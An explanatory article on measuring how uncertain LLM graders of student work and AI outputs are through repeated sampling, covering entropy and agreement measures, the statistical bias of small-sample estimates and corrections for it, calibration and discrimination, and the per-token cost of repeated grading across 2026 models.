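# Estimating the uncertainty of language-model graders by repeated sampling, and what it costs

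## How a model's grade is sampled and its disagreement measured

A model grader is a large language model that grades work. Teachers and education researchers use such graders on students' essays, short answers and lab notebooks. AI developers use them on the outputs of other AI models. Most of the literature on that use calls the grader an "LLM judge", and its verdict is often a choice between two answers. A grader can give the same work different grades on different occasions, so anyone who relies on the grades needs some idea of how far to trust each one. A common way to estimate this is to ask for the grade several times and see how much the results disagree. But each repetition costs money and takes time, and a handful of repetitions gives only a rough estimate.

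Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertain Is the Grade?*, compared ways of measuring this uncertainty on student work. In their description, a grader receives the question, a rubric defining what earns each mark, the student's answer, and sometimes a few marked answers as examples. It returns a grade from a short fixed list, such as 0 to 3, and often a written rationale. An *item* is one piece of work with its question and rubric, and a *call* is one query that returns one grade.

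### Why the same work gets different grades

A language model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts these scores into probabilities and draws a token at random according to them. The probability of token i is exp(z_i / T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens, where T is a setting called the temperature. A higher temperature makes the draw more random. Suppose the grade can only be the token "3" or the token "2", with scores of 2 and 1. The grader returns a 3 about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 88% of the time at 0.5, and the share approaches 100% as T approaches 0.

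If the grader writes its rationale before the grade, the randomness begins with the rationale. One rationale may start by noting a missing unit and another by noting the student's sound method, and each opening shifts the probabilities of everything that follows, including the grade.

A temperature of 0 reduces the variation but does not fully eliminate it. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent an open model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The texts differed because computers round as they add, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, and that order depends on how many other users' requests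 the server is handling at the same time. Once the engineers fixed the order regardless of load, all 1,000 texts were identical.

Lowering the temperature also makes graders more consistent, but it doesn't remove all variation. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering it from 1 to 0 cut the rate at which a judge's verdict flipped between repeated trials from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. In *Beyond Unit Tests*, Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026) graded 23 student machine-learning notebooks five times with each of four OpenAI models. With gpt-4.1, which accepts a temperature of 0, 65.2% of students got the same total all five times. With gpt-5, which required a temperature of at least 1 in their setup, 13.0% did. The two models differ in more than temperature, so temperature may not explain the whole gap. Comparing totals is also a strict test,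 because one changed mark anywhere in a notebook usually changes the total.

### The grade distribution and how to get at it

If a grader were given the same item over and over, the share of calls returning each grade would approach a fixed value, such as 62% for threes, 25% for twos and 13% for ones. These shares are the *grade distribution*, which any measure of the grader's uncertainty is meant to estimate.

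The distribution of scores depends on the model, prompt and temperature as well as on the item. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports a small check of temperature's effect on the grading of 30 AI responses, with five judge scores per response at each temperature. The average standard deviation of the scores for one response was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The responses were the same at every temperature, so a wide spread does not directly measure how hard an item is to grade.

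A single call can give the distribution if the model's probabilities for each possible grade token are available. But when the model writes a rationale first, those probabilities apply only to that rationale, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that they are often more concentrated around one score after the model has reasoned. Many providers also hide the probabilities. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, requires developers to remove the temperature setting and the request for token probabilities unless they switch reasoning off, which GPT-6 Astra does not allow. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* likewise tells developers to omit the temperature setting, and reasoning is always on.

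*Repeated sampling* avoids the problem. The user sends the same item to the same grader N times with random decoding and collects the N grades. The method needs only the grades from the provider, so it works on both open and closed models. Li and colleagues restricted their benchmark to methods of this kind for that reason.

### Four measures from the counts

Let p(g) be the share of the N grades that equal g. Researchers commonly compute four measures from these shares. The table shows each measure for five calls that returned 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1.

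| Measure | Formula | Value for 3, 3, 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of distinct grades | count of grades g with p(g) > 0 | 3 |
| Agreement rate | largest p(g) | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| Categorical entropy | −Σ p(g) ln p(g) | 0.95 |
| Gap between the two most common grades | largest p(g) minus second-largest p(g) | 3/5 − 1/5 = 0.4 |

The entropy is the sum of one term for each grade that occurred: 0.6 × 0.51 for the threes, and 0.2 × 1.61 each for the two and the one. It is 0 when all calls agree, and it grows as the grades spread more evenly over more values. (Logarithms to base 2 would give 1.37, but the base only changes the unit.) A high agreement rate and a wide gap both mean low uncertainty, so Li and colleagues subtract each from 1 so that higher values mean more uncertainty on all four measures. In the example, this gives 0.4 for agreement and 0.6 for the gap.

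The measures can rank two items differently. A second item with grades 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 also has an agreement rate of 0.6. Its entropy is lower than the first item's, at 0.67, because only two grades occur, so by entropy it is more certain. But its gap is also smaller, at 0.2, because the second most common grade is close behind, so by the gap it is less certain. The argument for using the gap is that entropy can be too sensitive to rare stray grades, while the agreement rate ignores how the remaining votes are distributed.

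None of the four measures accounts for how far apart the grades are. The sets 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 3, 3, 3, 0, 0 get identical values on all of them, though a teacher would worry far more about the second. One reason to leave distance out is that grade labels have an order, but the step from 0 to 1 may not mean the same as the step from 2 to 3.

Rationales need a different treatment because two of them almost never match word for word. *Semantic entropy* groups the sampled rationales by meaning, counting two as the same when each logically implies the other. It then applies the entropy formula in the table to the share of samples in each group. Other measures skip the grouping and score how similar the rationales are to one another.

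### What the samples are for

People resample a grader for different ends, and the number of calls they need depends on which end they have in mind.

Some researchers combine the N grades by majority vote or by taking the mean to get a better grade. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* used token probabilities on AI outputs and found that the mean consistently did better than the single most likely score. *TrustJudge* (2025) offers the explanation that picking the most likely score throws away the rest of the distribution. For example, two answers may each have a 60% chance of a 4, with the remaining 40% on 5 for one answer and on 1 for the other. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the means are 4.4 and 2.8. Averaging assumes that the grades behave like numbers, which isn't true of some scales. In one dataset that Li and colleagues used, 0 stands for an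 irrelevant answer, 1 for one that contradicts the reference and 2 for a partly correct one, so the mean of "irrelevant" and "partly correct" would be "contradictory".

Others want to know how uncertain the grader is about a particular item, usually so that they can send doubtful items to a human, which is called *flagging*. This takes more samples than finding the grader's usual verdict. Suppose a pass-or-fail grader returns "pass" on 80% of calls for a certain item. A majority vote over five calls will be "pass" 94% of the time, so five calls work well for finding the usual verdict. But all five calls will agree about a third of the time, and the grader will then appear to have no uncertainty about the item.

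To estimate an average over many items, such as a class mean or a model's benchmark score, one call per item can be enough, because the random errors largely cancel. If those errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the random error in the mean of 500 items has a standard deviation of only about 0.02 points. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports, for example, that the average error of a DeepSeek physics grader working without a model solution stayed between 0.185 and 0.197, as a fraction, at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8.

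Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured how noise in single verdicts affects a ranking of models. The judges, all at temperature 0, compared answers from ten AI models with those of a fixed baseline model, and each judge ran ten times. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts, the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a flip rate of 4.9% on individual verdicts. The set of top models at every cut-off was still the same in all ten runs, and only some neighbours in the middle of the ranking changed places. The noise did not cancel out as well for two noisier judges from the Claude Sonnet family, whose own top three or top five changed in roughly half of the comparisons between runs. Many neighbouring ranks were also too close to separate statistically. Ayyagari attributed this to the limited number of prompts, which more calls per prompt would not fix.

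### Calibration and discrimination

An uncertainty score for a single item is useful only if it is related to whether the grade is right. Researchers check this against human grades by testing two separate properties.

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. When a grader is well calibrated, about 80% of the grades it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which puts grades with similar confidence into bins and averages the difference between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its size. Suppose a grader marks 100 items five times each and the agreement rate serves as the confidence. On 80 items all five calls agree, and 64 of those majority grades are correct, so confidence is 1.0 and accuracy is 0.8. On the other 20 items the agreement rate is 0.6 and 12 majority grades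 are correct, so confidence and accuracy are both 0.6. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.16.

*Discrimination* is how well the score ranks wrong grades above right ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong grade has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect. For example, if two wrong grades have uncertainties of 0.4 and 0, and three right ones have 0.2, 0 and 0, there are six pairs to compare. The wrong grade at 0.4 is higher than all three right ones, and the wrong grade at 0 is lower than one and tied with two, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67.

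A confidence score can be well calibrated without separating correct grades from incorrect ones. A grader that is right on 75% of items and reports a confidence of 0.75 on every one has an ECE of 0, but its AUROC is 0.5, so the score does not help in choosing which items to flag.

Repeated sampling also fails to detect *unanimous errors*, wrong grades that come back on every call. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) had seven open models give yes-or-no verdicts on students' science answers, five times each. All five verdicts agreed in 89.5% of cases, but the majority verdicts were wrong on at least a fifth of the items in every dataset. Even if the majority was wrong in all of the remaining 10.5% of cases, at least 47% of the errors must have been unanimous.

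### Origins in question answering

Sampling a model repeatedly and measuring its disagreement both began as tools for answering questions. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 lines of reasoning per question and took the most common final answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. They expected correct lines of reasoning to agree on an answer more often than faulty ones, so agreement could also indicate confidence. Their method required answers from a fixed set, which a grading scale provides.

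Semantic entropy came a year later, for questions with free-form answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, illustrated it with a question about the capital of France. If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy over the wordings is 0.94. Merging the first two answers, which mean the same thing, lowers it to 0.33, which better reflects that the model is nearly sure. Kuhn and colleagues weighted each meaning by the model's own probabilities, whereas Li and colleagues, who adopted the measure for grading, count samples.

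The two studies that tested uncertainty measures on grading student work used smaller samples, five per item, and found weaker results. On GSM8K, *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) reports an ECE of 0.054 and an AUROC of 0.891 for agreement among sampled answers. For student grading, Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues found an average ECE of 0.229 and AUROC values between 0.54 and 0.58. The models and sample sizes differ, so the comparison is rough, but the form of the task may explain part of the gap. Wrong answers in arithmetic can be any number, so they tend to scatter. A yes-or-no grader can give only one wrong verdict per item, so its errors can agree with each other as easily as its correct verdicts do.

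## What statistical theory says about estimates from a few samples

Suppose a grader marks an answer on a scale from 0 to 3 and, over unlimited calls, would return a 3 on 70% of them, a 2 on 20%, a 1 on 8% and a 0 on 2%. This grade distribution has an entropy of 0.85 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). A teacher who pays for five calls sees only five grades and computes the entropy from the share of each grade among them. Statisticians call the result the *plug-in estimate* because it plugs the observed shares into the entropy formula as if they were the true ones.

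With four possible grades, five calls can split in only six ways. In a 3–1–1 split, for example, three calls agree and two other grades come up once each. The table gives the chance of each split for this item and the resulting entropy.

| Split of the five grades | Chance | Plug-in entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (unanimous) | 16.8% | 0 |
| 4–1 | 36.7% | 0.50 |
| 3–2 | 20.3% | 0.67 |
| 3–1–1 | 16.1% | 0.95 |
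| 2–2–1 | 8.7% | 1.05 |
| 2–1–1–1 | 1.3% | 1.33 |

On this item, entropy estimates from five calls average 0.58, about a third below the true value (a bias of about −0.27). About one time in six, all five calls agree and the estimate is zero. The standard deviation of the estimates is 0.33, so the random error is somewhat larger than the bias.

### Why the plug-in entropy is too low

The estimate is too low partly because some grades never appear in the sample, and a missing grade adds nothing to the estimated entropy. In five calls, the 1 is missing 66% of the time and the 0 is missing 90% of the time. But the estimate is too low on average even when every grade appears. For example, if the grader is split exactly 50/50 on a pass-or-fail item, the true entropy is 0.69. Five calls cannot split evenly, so the highest possible estimate is 0.67, from a 3–2 split.

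Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, gives a short general proof. Let p(g) be the observed share of grade g, as before, let π(g) be its true probability, and let H be the true entropy. Then

plug-in entropy = H + Σ [π(g) − p(g)] ln π(g) − D, where D = Σ p(g) ln [p(g) / π(g)].

The first sum averages to zero over repeated samples, because each observed share equals the true probability on average. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the observed shares are from the true probabilities. It is never negative and is zero only when the two match. On average, the plug-in entropy is therefore too low by the mean of D, unless the grader always returns the same grade.

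The same expression gives the approximate size of the bias. When N is large, D is close to the sum of [p(g) − π(g)]² / 2π(g). The average of [p(g) − π(g)]² is π(g)[1 − π(g)]/N, so each grade contributes [1 − π(g)]/2N. If m grades have non-zero probability, the contributions add up to (m − 1)/2N. For the example this is 3/10, or 0.30, which is close to the actual 0.27 even though N is only five. Paninski also proves that, for any N, the bias is at most ln[1 + (m − 1)/N], which is 0.47 here.

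The *Miller–Madow correction* adds the missing amount back:

corrected entropy = plug-in entropy + (k − 1)/2N,

where k is the number of distinct grades in the sample. A 4–1 split rises from 0.50 to 0.60. On the example item the average rises only from 0.58 to 0.69, because five calls turn up 2.1 distinct grades on average, not four. The correction also widens the scatter, from 0.33 to 0.40. The typical error (the root of the mean squared error, which combines bias and scatter) is 0.43 both before and after.

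Replacing k with the number of grades on the scale, four, would give an average of 0.88, which is about right for this item. But for a grader that returns a 3 every time, the plug-in estimate already equals the true entropy of zero, and this correction would wrongly raise it to 0.30.

Another common correction, the *jackknife*, recomputes the entropy with each call left out in turn and uses the change to estimate what a larger sample would give. Its average on the example is 0.79. But it can overshoot badly, as with a 2–1–1–1 split, where it gives 1.95 even though the maximum entropy for four grades is 1.39.

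No formula that estimates entropy from the counts in a fixed number of calls is unbiased for every grader. The average of any such estimate is a polynomial in the true probabilities, but entropy is not a polynomial because it contains logarithms. Grassberger (2021), in *On Generalized Schürmann Entropy Estimators*, presents a family of estimators that have no bias and finite variance for special parameter values, and notes that many believe this is impossible. The polynomial argument implies that, with a fixed number of calls, those values cannot be the same for all distributions.

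More calls always reduce the bias, and they reduce it faster than the standard deviation. The bias falls roughly in proportion to 1/N and the standard deviation in proportion to 1/√N. With twenty calls, the average estimate for the example is 0.77, a bias of 0.08, while the standard deviation is still a little under 0.2. Paninski's rule of thumb is that, in the worst case, the standard deviation overtakes the bias when N is greater than (m / ln m)², or about eight calls for four grades.

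The problem is much worse on a fine scale. Five calls cannot give a plug-in entropy above ln 5, or 1.61 nats, while a grader that gives every whole mark from 0 to 100 equally often has an entropy of 4.62 nats. The corrections help little. Paninski finds that for a uniform distribution, with very few calls compared with the number of possible values, Miller–Madow recovers only half a nat and the jackknife one nat. Grouping percentage marks into a few bands before computing the entropy avoids most of the problem but ignores disagreement within a band.

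### Ties and reversals in a ranking

Someone who flags items for human review may only need to know which items have higher entropy, in which case a bias that lowered every estimate equally would be harmless. A bigger problem is that the estimate is coarse. With five calls on a 0–3 scale, it can take only the six values in the table, and the agreement rate can take only four (1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4). Ten calls allow 23 different splits over the four grades, and twenty allow 108.

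Items with very different grade distributions often get the same entropy estimate. A second item, on which the grader returns a 3 on 90% of calls and a 2 on the other 10%, has a true entropy of 0.33, well under half that of the example item. Yet with five calls per item, a 4–1 split occurs 37% of the time for the first item and 33% for the second. The plug-in entropy from those five calls ranks the two items correctly 66% of the time, ties them 24% of the time and reverses them 10% of the time.

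Unanimous items form the largest group of ties, and they limit how well any measure based on the counts can separate correct grades from wrong ones. Suppose all five calls agree on 80% of the correctly graded items and on 60% of the wrongly graded ones. If we draw one item from each group, both are unanimous 48% of the time, and each such pair counts as half in the AUROC. In another 12% of pairs, the wrong grade is unanimous and the correct one is not, so the measure ranks them in the wrong order. Even if it orders all the remaining pairs perfectly, its AUROC cannot exceed 0.64. Unanimity therefore partly explains the low values that Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues found on student answers, most of which got unanimous verdicts.

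The Miller–Madow correction and the jackknife both leave the entropy estimate at zero for unanimous samples. They also keep the six values in the same order, so the AUROC at five calls per item doesn't change. Correction matters for ranking when items have received different numbers of calls. Plug-in entropy has a larger bias with five calls than with twenty, so without correction the item with fewer calls would look too certain.

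### The precision of the agreement rate

The agreement rate is easier to analyse than entropy because it is a simple proportion. *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* (Hausser and Strimmer, 2008) gives the standard result that an observed share has a variance of π(1 − π)/N, and the standard error is the square root of this. For the 3 in the example, with π = 0.7, the standard error is 0.20 at five calls and 0.10 at twenty. A true rate of 0.6 or 0.9 could therefore easily produce an observed agreement of 0.8 in five calls.

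The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of N, so halving it takes four times as many calls. Reducing it from 0.10 to 0.05 on this item would take 80 calls in total.

The agreement rate also has a small bias toward overconfidence, because the most common grade in a sample is often overrepresented by chance. On the example item, the agreement rate over five calls averages 0.72, against a true 0.70. The bias grows as the leading grades get closer in probability. For a pass-or-fail grader split 50/50, the agreement rate over five calls averages 0.69, since it can never be below 0.6.

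### What a unanimous sample rules out

When all calls return the same grade, the estimated standard error is zero, which would suggest perfect knowledge of the grader. A better approach is to ask how often the grader could disagree with that grade and still produce a unanimous sample. Let d be the *dissent rate*, the probability that a single call returns some other grade. All N calls then return the common grade with probability (1 − d)^N. The largest d that is compatible with the data at 95% confidence is the one for which this probability is 5%:

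d = 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

If five calls all return the same grade, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of further calls that would return a different one is 45%. A grader with that rate of differing grades would still produce five identical grades one time in twenty. Twenty unanimous calls lower the limit to 14%, and 59 lower it to 5%. For larger numbers of unanimous calls, N, the limit is approximately 3/N.

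These are upper limits, and most items with five identical grades probably have much lower dissent rates. Five calls on one item are too few to show how much lower, but the results from a whole class can help. If a grader is nearly deterministic on almost everything it marks, a unanimous sample probably comes from a nearly deterministic item.

The limit concerns only what the grader would do on further calls, not whether the grade is right.

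### Calls needed to find the majority grade

Users who only want the grade that the grader would give most often need a number of calls, N, that depends on the true gap in frequency between the two most common grades. The observed gap has a random error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. This error must be small compared with the true gap to identify the most common grade reliably, so the required N is proportional to one over the square of the gap.

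Under the normal approximation, a pass-or-fail grader needs about 2.7(1 − gap²)/gap² calls on an item for a 95% chance that the majority matches its more likely verdict, where gap is the difference between the probabilities of a pass and a fail on a single call.

| True split | Gap | Calls for 95% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 0.6 | about 5 |
| 60/40 | 0.2 | about 65 |
| 55/45 | 0.1 | about 270 |

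The 0–3 example has a gap of 0.5 between the 3 and the 2, and about nine calls are enough.

McDiarmid's inequality gives a guarantee of the same form without relying on the normal approximation. The inequality, which Paninski uses to bound the scatter of entropy estimates, applies to any quantity that a single observation can change only slightly. Changing one call moves the observed gap by at most 2/N, so the probability that the observed gap differs from the true gap by at least the size of the true gap is at most 2 exp(−N × gap²/2). For a 55/45 split, this bound falls to 5% at about 740 calls. The guarantee requires more calls than the normal approximation, but in both cases halving the gap multiplies the number of calls by about four.

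Finding out which side of a 55/45 split is ahead takes 270 calls, more than most people would pay for. Far fewer calls are enough to show that the grader's verdicts are divided, since the share of passes has a standard error of 0.11 after twenty calls. A user with a human marker available can flag the item at that point.

### Estimators that start from a prior

Several methods try to estimate entropy more accurately from the same few grades. One group of methods relies on an assumption about what grade distributions usually look like. The simplest version adds α imaginary calls to the count of each possible grade before computing the shares. This is a Bayesian estimate with a Dirichlet prior, a standard probability distribution over sets of shares. With α = 0.5 and four possible grades, it adds two imaginary calls in total, spread evenly over the scale.

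The choice of α matters a great deal, but Hausser and Strimmer report no general agreement on which value to use. In their simulations, with 1,000 categories and between 10 and 10,000 observations, values of 0.5 and 1 worked very well when the probability was spread over many categories but failed completely when a few categories held nearly all of it. A grader that puts nearly all its probability on one score for most items resembles the second case, though it has far fewer categories.

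Their own method lets the data decide how strong the assumption should be. It takes a weighted average of the observed shares and a uniform distribution, an approach that goes back to the statisticians James and Stein. The weight on the uniform distribution is

λ = [1 − Σ p(g)²] / [(N − 1) Σ (1/m − p(g))²],

with m the number of grades on the scale. A 4–1 split gives λ = 0.19, which turns the observed shares of 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0 into 0.70, 0.21, 0.05 and 0.05. The entropy rises from 0.50 to 0.86. That happens to be almost exactly right for the example item. For a unanimous sample the numerator is zero, so λ is zero and so is the entropy.

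Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, apply the Bayesian approach to semantic entropy, the version that groups sampled answers by meaning. They do not compute one corrected set of shares. They consider every possible set of probabilities, weight each by how plausible it is given the prior and the counts, and average the entropies. When the number of meanings K is known, the result has a closed formula:

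estimate = ψ(1 + Kα + N) − Σ [(α + c_j)/(Kα + N)] ψ(α + c_j + 1),

where c_j is the number of samples with meaning j and ψ is the digamma function, a smooth function close to the logarithm. A second formula gives the variance of the entropy, which measures how unsure the estimate still is. The method can therefore choose N for each question separately: it keeps sampling until the variance falls below a chosen level, so harder questions get more samples.

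For open-ended questions K is unknown, so Ciosek and colleagues averaged over its plausible values, which they learned from 200 training questions per dataset. They also used the probability that the model assigned to each sampled answer. If a model gives one wording a probability of 0.6, its meaning must have a probability of at least 0.6, so the method discards every distribution that gives that meaning less.

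Across three open models and four question-answering datasets, the method needed on average 59% of the samples that standard semantic entropy needed to reach the same AUROC for detecting wrong answers. The advantage was largest with the fewest samples. With Llama 2 on TriviaQA, for example, the AUROC at two samples was 0.737, against 0.670 for the plug-in estimate. At five samples it was 0.763 against 0.734, and at eight 0.778 against 0.761. Even a single sample gave 0.688, whereas counting answers can give only 0.5 because one sample contains no disagreement. The improvement at one sample must therefore come from the answer probabilities.

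### Estimators that allow for unseen meanings

A second group of methods estimates how much the sample has missed. Ecologists face the same problem when they catch a few insects and want to know how many species live in a forest. They use the *Good–Turing estimate*, which is based on the number of species caught exactly once. If many species have turned up only once, others have probably not turned up at all. The estimated *coverage*, the total probability of the species seen so far, is 1 − f/N, where f is the number of species caught once and N is the number of insects caught. The *Chao–Shen estimator* uses coverage to correct the entropy estimate. It multiplies each species' observed share by the coverage, then gives extra weight to rare species to make up for those the sample probably missed.

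*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to sampled answers, treating meanings as species. It calls the number of possible meanings the *semantic alphabet size*. The Good–Turing estimate of this number is k/(1 − f/N), where k is the number of meanings in the sample, f is the number that appear only once, and N is the number of answers. The estimate is undefined when every answer has a different meaning, because the coverage, 1 − f/N, is then zero. The paper therefore combines it with a second estimate based on how strongly each answer implies each of the others. The hybrid is the larger of the two estimates, or the second alone when Good–Turing is undefined.

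To test it, they treated the semantic entropy of 100 answers as the truth and tried to estimate it from ten. Across five open models and four datasets, the plug-in entropy was too low on average, and the hybrid had the smallest squared error in all 20 combinations. The improvement was greatest where questions had many acceptable answers. For the model Gemma 3, the mean squared error fell from 1.79 to 0.69 on a biomedical dataset, but only from 0.09 to 0.06 on HotpotQA, where each question has one answer. The method can also overestimate entropy. In three cases, a very rare meaning appeared by chance among the first ten answers, and the estimate was at least ten times too high.

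When McCabe and colleagues used the scores to detect wrong answers, the alphabet size alone did at least as well as the corrected entropy. Counting the probable meanings may therefore be enough when the aim is only to rank items.

*SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) replaces the Good–Turing step. It starts with a guess at the *missing mass*, the total probability of all unseen labels. It scales down the observed shares to make room for this mass, which it spreads evenly over the estimated number of unseen labels. The resulting distribution is used to calculate how much probability a sample of N would miss on average, and the final estimate is the guess that equals this average. For a 4–1 split with two grades unseen, the estimate is 0.18, compared with 0.20 from Good–Turing. If the two observed grades are the 3 and the 2 of the example, the true missing mass is 0.10, so both estimates are too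 high.

McCabe and Huang simulated samples of ten from 72 distributions with between 2 and 50 labels. When there were more labels than samples, SENECA had the lowest average error for all eight families of distribution. For uniform distributions, its error was 0.49, against 1.39 for the plug-in estimate. With ten labels or fewer, the gains were much smaller (0.25 against 0.33), and James–Stein sometimes did better. They say James–Stein may be preferable when one knows in advance that there are few labels, as with a short grading scale.

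SENECA, Chao–Shen, James–Stein and two other corrected estimators were all better than the plug-in entropy at detecting wrong answers from five models on six datasets. The five corrected estimators had AUROC values within 0.00055 of one another, so the choice among them hardly affected detection.

Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Unseen Mass*, designed the SHADE estimator for the smallest samples. Like the hybrid of McCabe and colleagues, it combines a coverage estimate with a measure of how the answers relate to one another. The coverage estimate uses meanings seen twice as well as those seen once. The two methods each give an estimate of alphabet size. SHADE takes a weighted average of these estimates when coverage is high and uses a value close to the larger one when coverage is low. It then applies a Miller–Madow term and converts the result to entropy with a Chao–Shen type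 of calculation.

A more accurate estimate of a model's uncertainty does not always separate right answers from wrong ones better. With five samples, SHADE's estimate of the number of meanings was off by 2.86 on average, compared with 4.18 for a simple count. Its mean AUROC for detecting wrong answers over four datasets was 0.694, compared with 0.671 for plug-in entropy. With ten samples, SHADE's count was still more accurate, but plug-in entropy detected wrong answers better, with a mean AUROC of 0.705 to SHADE's 0.694.

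### What carries over to grades

All four tests of these methods on language models used question answering, where nobody can list the possible answers in advance. In grading, the rubric lists the possible grades, so there is no need to estimate how many there are. With a four-point scale, five calls already outnumber the possible grades. The methods for unseen meanings made most of their gains in cases with many more possibilities.

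The next table applies four of the formulas to the splits of the 0–3 example. The Bayesian column uses only the counts, with K = 4 and α = 0.5, the value Ciosek and colleagues used in their main tests.

| Split | Plug-in | Miller–Madow | Chao–Shen | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (unanimous) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 4–1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| 3–2 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 3–1–1 | 0.95 | 1.15 | 1.49 | 1.02 |
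| 2–2–1 | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.36 | 1.07 |
| 2–1–1–1 | 1.33 | 1.63 | 2.28 | 1.17 |
| Average (truth: 0.85) | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Typical error | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.15 |

Chao–Shen removes nearly all of the bias but has the largest typical error, because its estimates are so spread out. It also rates a 4–1 split as more uncertain than a 3–2 split, because a grade that appears only once suggests that others remain unseen. That inference makes sense for insect species in a forest, but on a four-point scale at most two grades can be missing, so a teacher would have good reason to treat the 3–2 split as more uncertain.

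The Bayesian estimate does far better than the others in this example because its prior happens to suit a moderately unsure grader. For a grader that always returns a 3, the true entropy is zero, but the estimate after five calls is 0.60. It would be 0.17 with α = 0.1 and 0.86 with α = 1. Ciosek and colleagues found that the choice among these values made little difference to their AUROC, which depends only on the order of the estimates, but it makes a large difference to anyone who flags every item above a fixed entropy. A school or developer with saved repeated grades could choose α to match how its grader usually behaves.

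The Bayesian and plug-in columns rank the six splits in the same order, so with five calls on every item, both estimates flag the same items first. Any improvement in ranking would have to come from the other parts of the method, such as using the answer probabilities, which many providers hide, or giving some items more calls than others.

None of the formulas in the table can distinguish between items whose grades are unanimous. Miller–Madow, Chao–Shen, James–Stein and SENECA all give zero for every such item, and the Bayesian estimate gives the same positive number for each. Telling these items apart requires either more calls or information beyond the grades.

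The written rationales are one source of such information, and the methods for unseen meanings suit them better because the set of possible rationales is open. Five calls may well produce five rationales with different meanings, in which case Good–Turing is undefined but the hybrid of McCabe and colleagues still gives an estimate. But rationales can differ even when the grade is not in doubt. One may praise the method in a lab report and another its clear diagram, and both may rightly end in a 3. The count of meanings also depends on the software that checks whether two texts mean the same thing. McCabe and colleagues warn that if it separates texts over small differences in wording, the entropy estimate can be too high, and correcting for unseen meanings would then raise it further.

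## What repeated grading costs in calls, money and time

A larger sample reduces both the bias and the scatter of an uncertainty estimate, but the bill grows in direct proportion to the number of calls. Providers charge by the token, with one price for input (the question, rubric and student's answer) and a higher one for output (the rationale and the grade). The total is

cost = items × N × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price).

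If 200 students each answer 10 questions, grading every answer once takes 2,000 calls, and grading every answer 20 times takes 40,000. Assume each call uses 1,500 input tokens and 500 output tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives a rule of thumb of about 0.75 words per token, so each call has roughly 1,100 words of input and 375 words of output.

GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models*. One call therefore costs 1.2 cents for the input and 2 cents for the output, or 3.2 cents in total. Grading the exam once costs $64, and grading it 20 times costs $1,280.

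The table gives the same calculation for other models at their standard prices in early December 2026. The last column assumes a grader that reasons at length and writes 3,000 tokens per grade. The Claude prices come from *Pricing* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and the Gemini prices from Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | 2,000 calls, 500 output tokens | 40,000 calls, 500 output tokens | 40,000 calls, 3,000 output tokens |
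|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $64 | $1,280 | $5,280 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Argon | $4 / $20 | $32 | $640 | $2,640 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 / $15 | $24 | $480 | $1,980 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $16 | $320 | $1,320 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | $8 | $160 | $660 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.80 | $16 | $66 |

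The choice of model affects the cost more than the number of samples does. At OpenAI's list prices, twenty grades per answer from GPT-6 Luna cost as much as one from GPT-6.2 Sol. But repeated sampling measures the uncertainty of the grader that produced the samples, so twenty grades from Luna are little help in estimating how reliable a single grade from Sol is.

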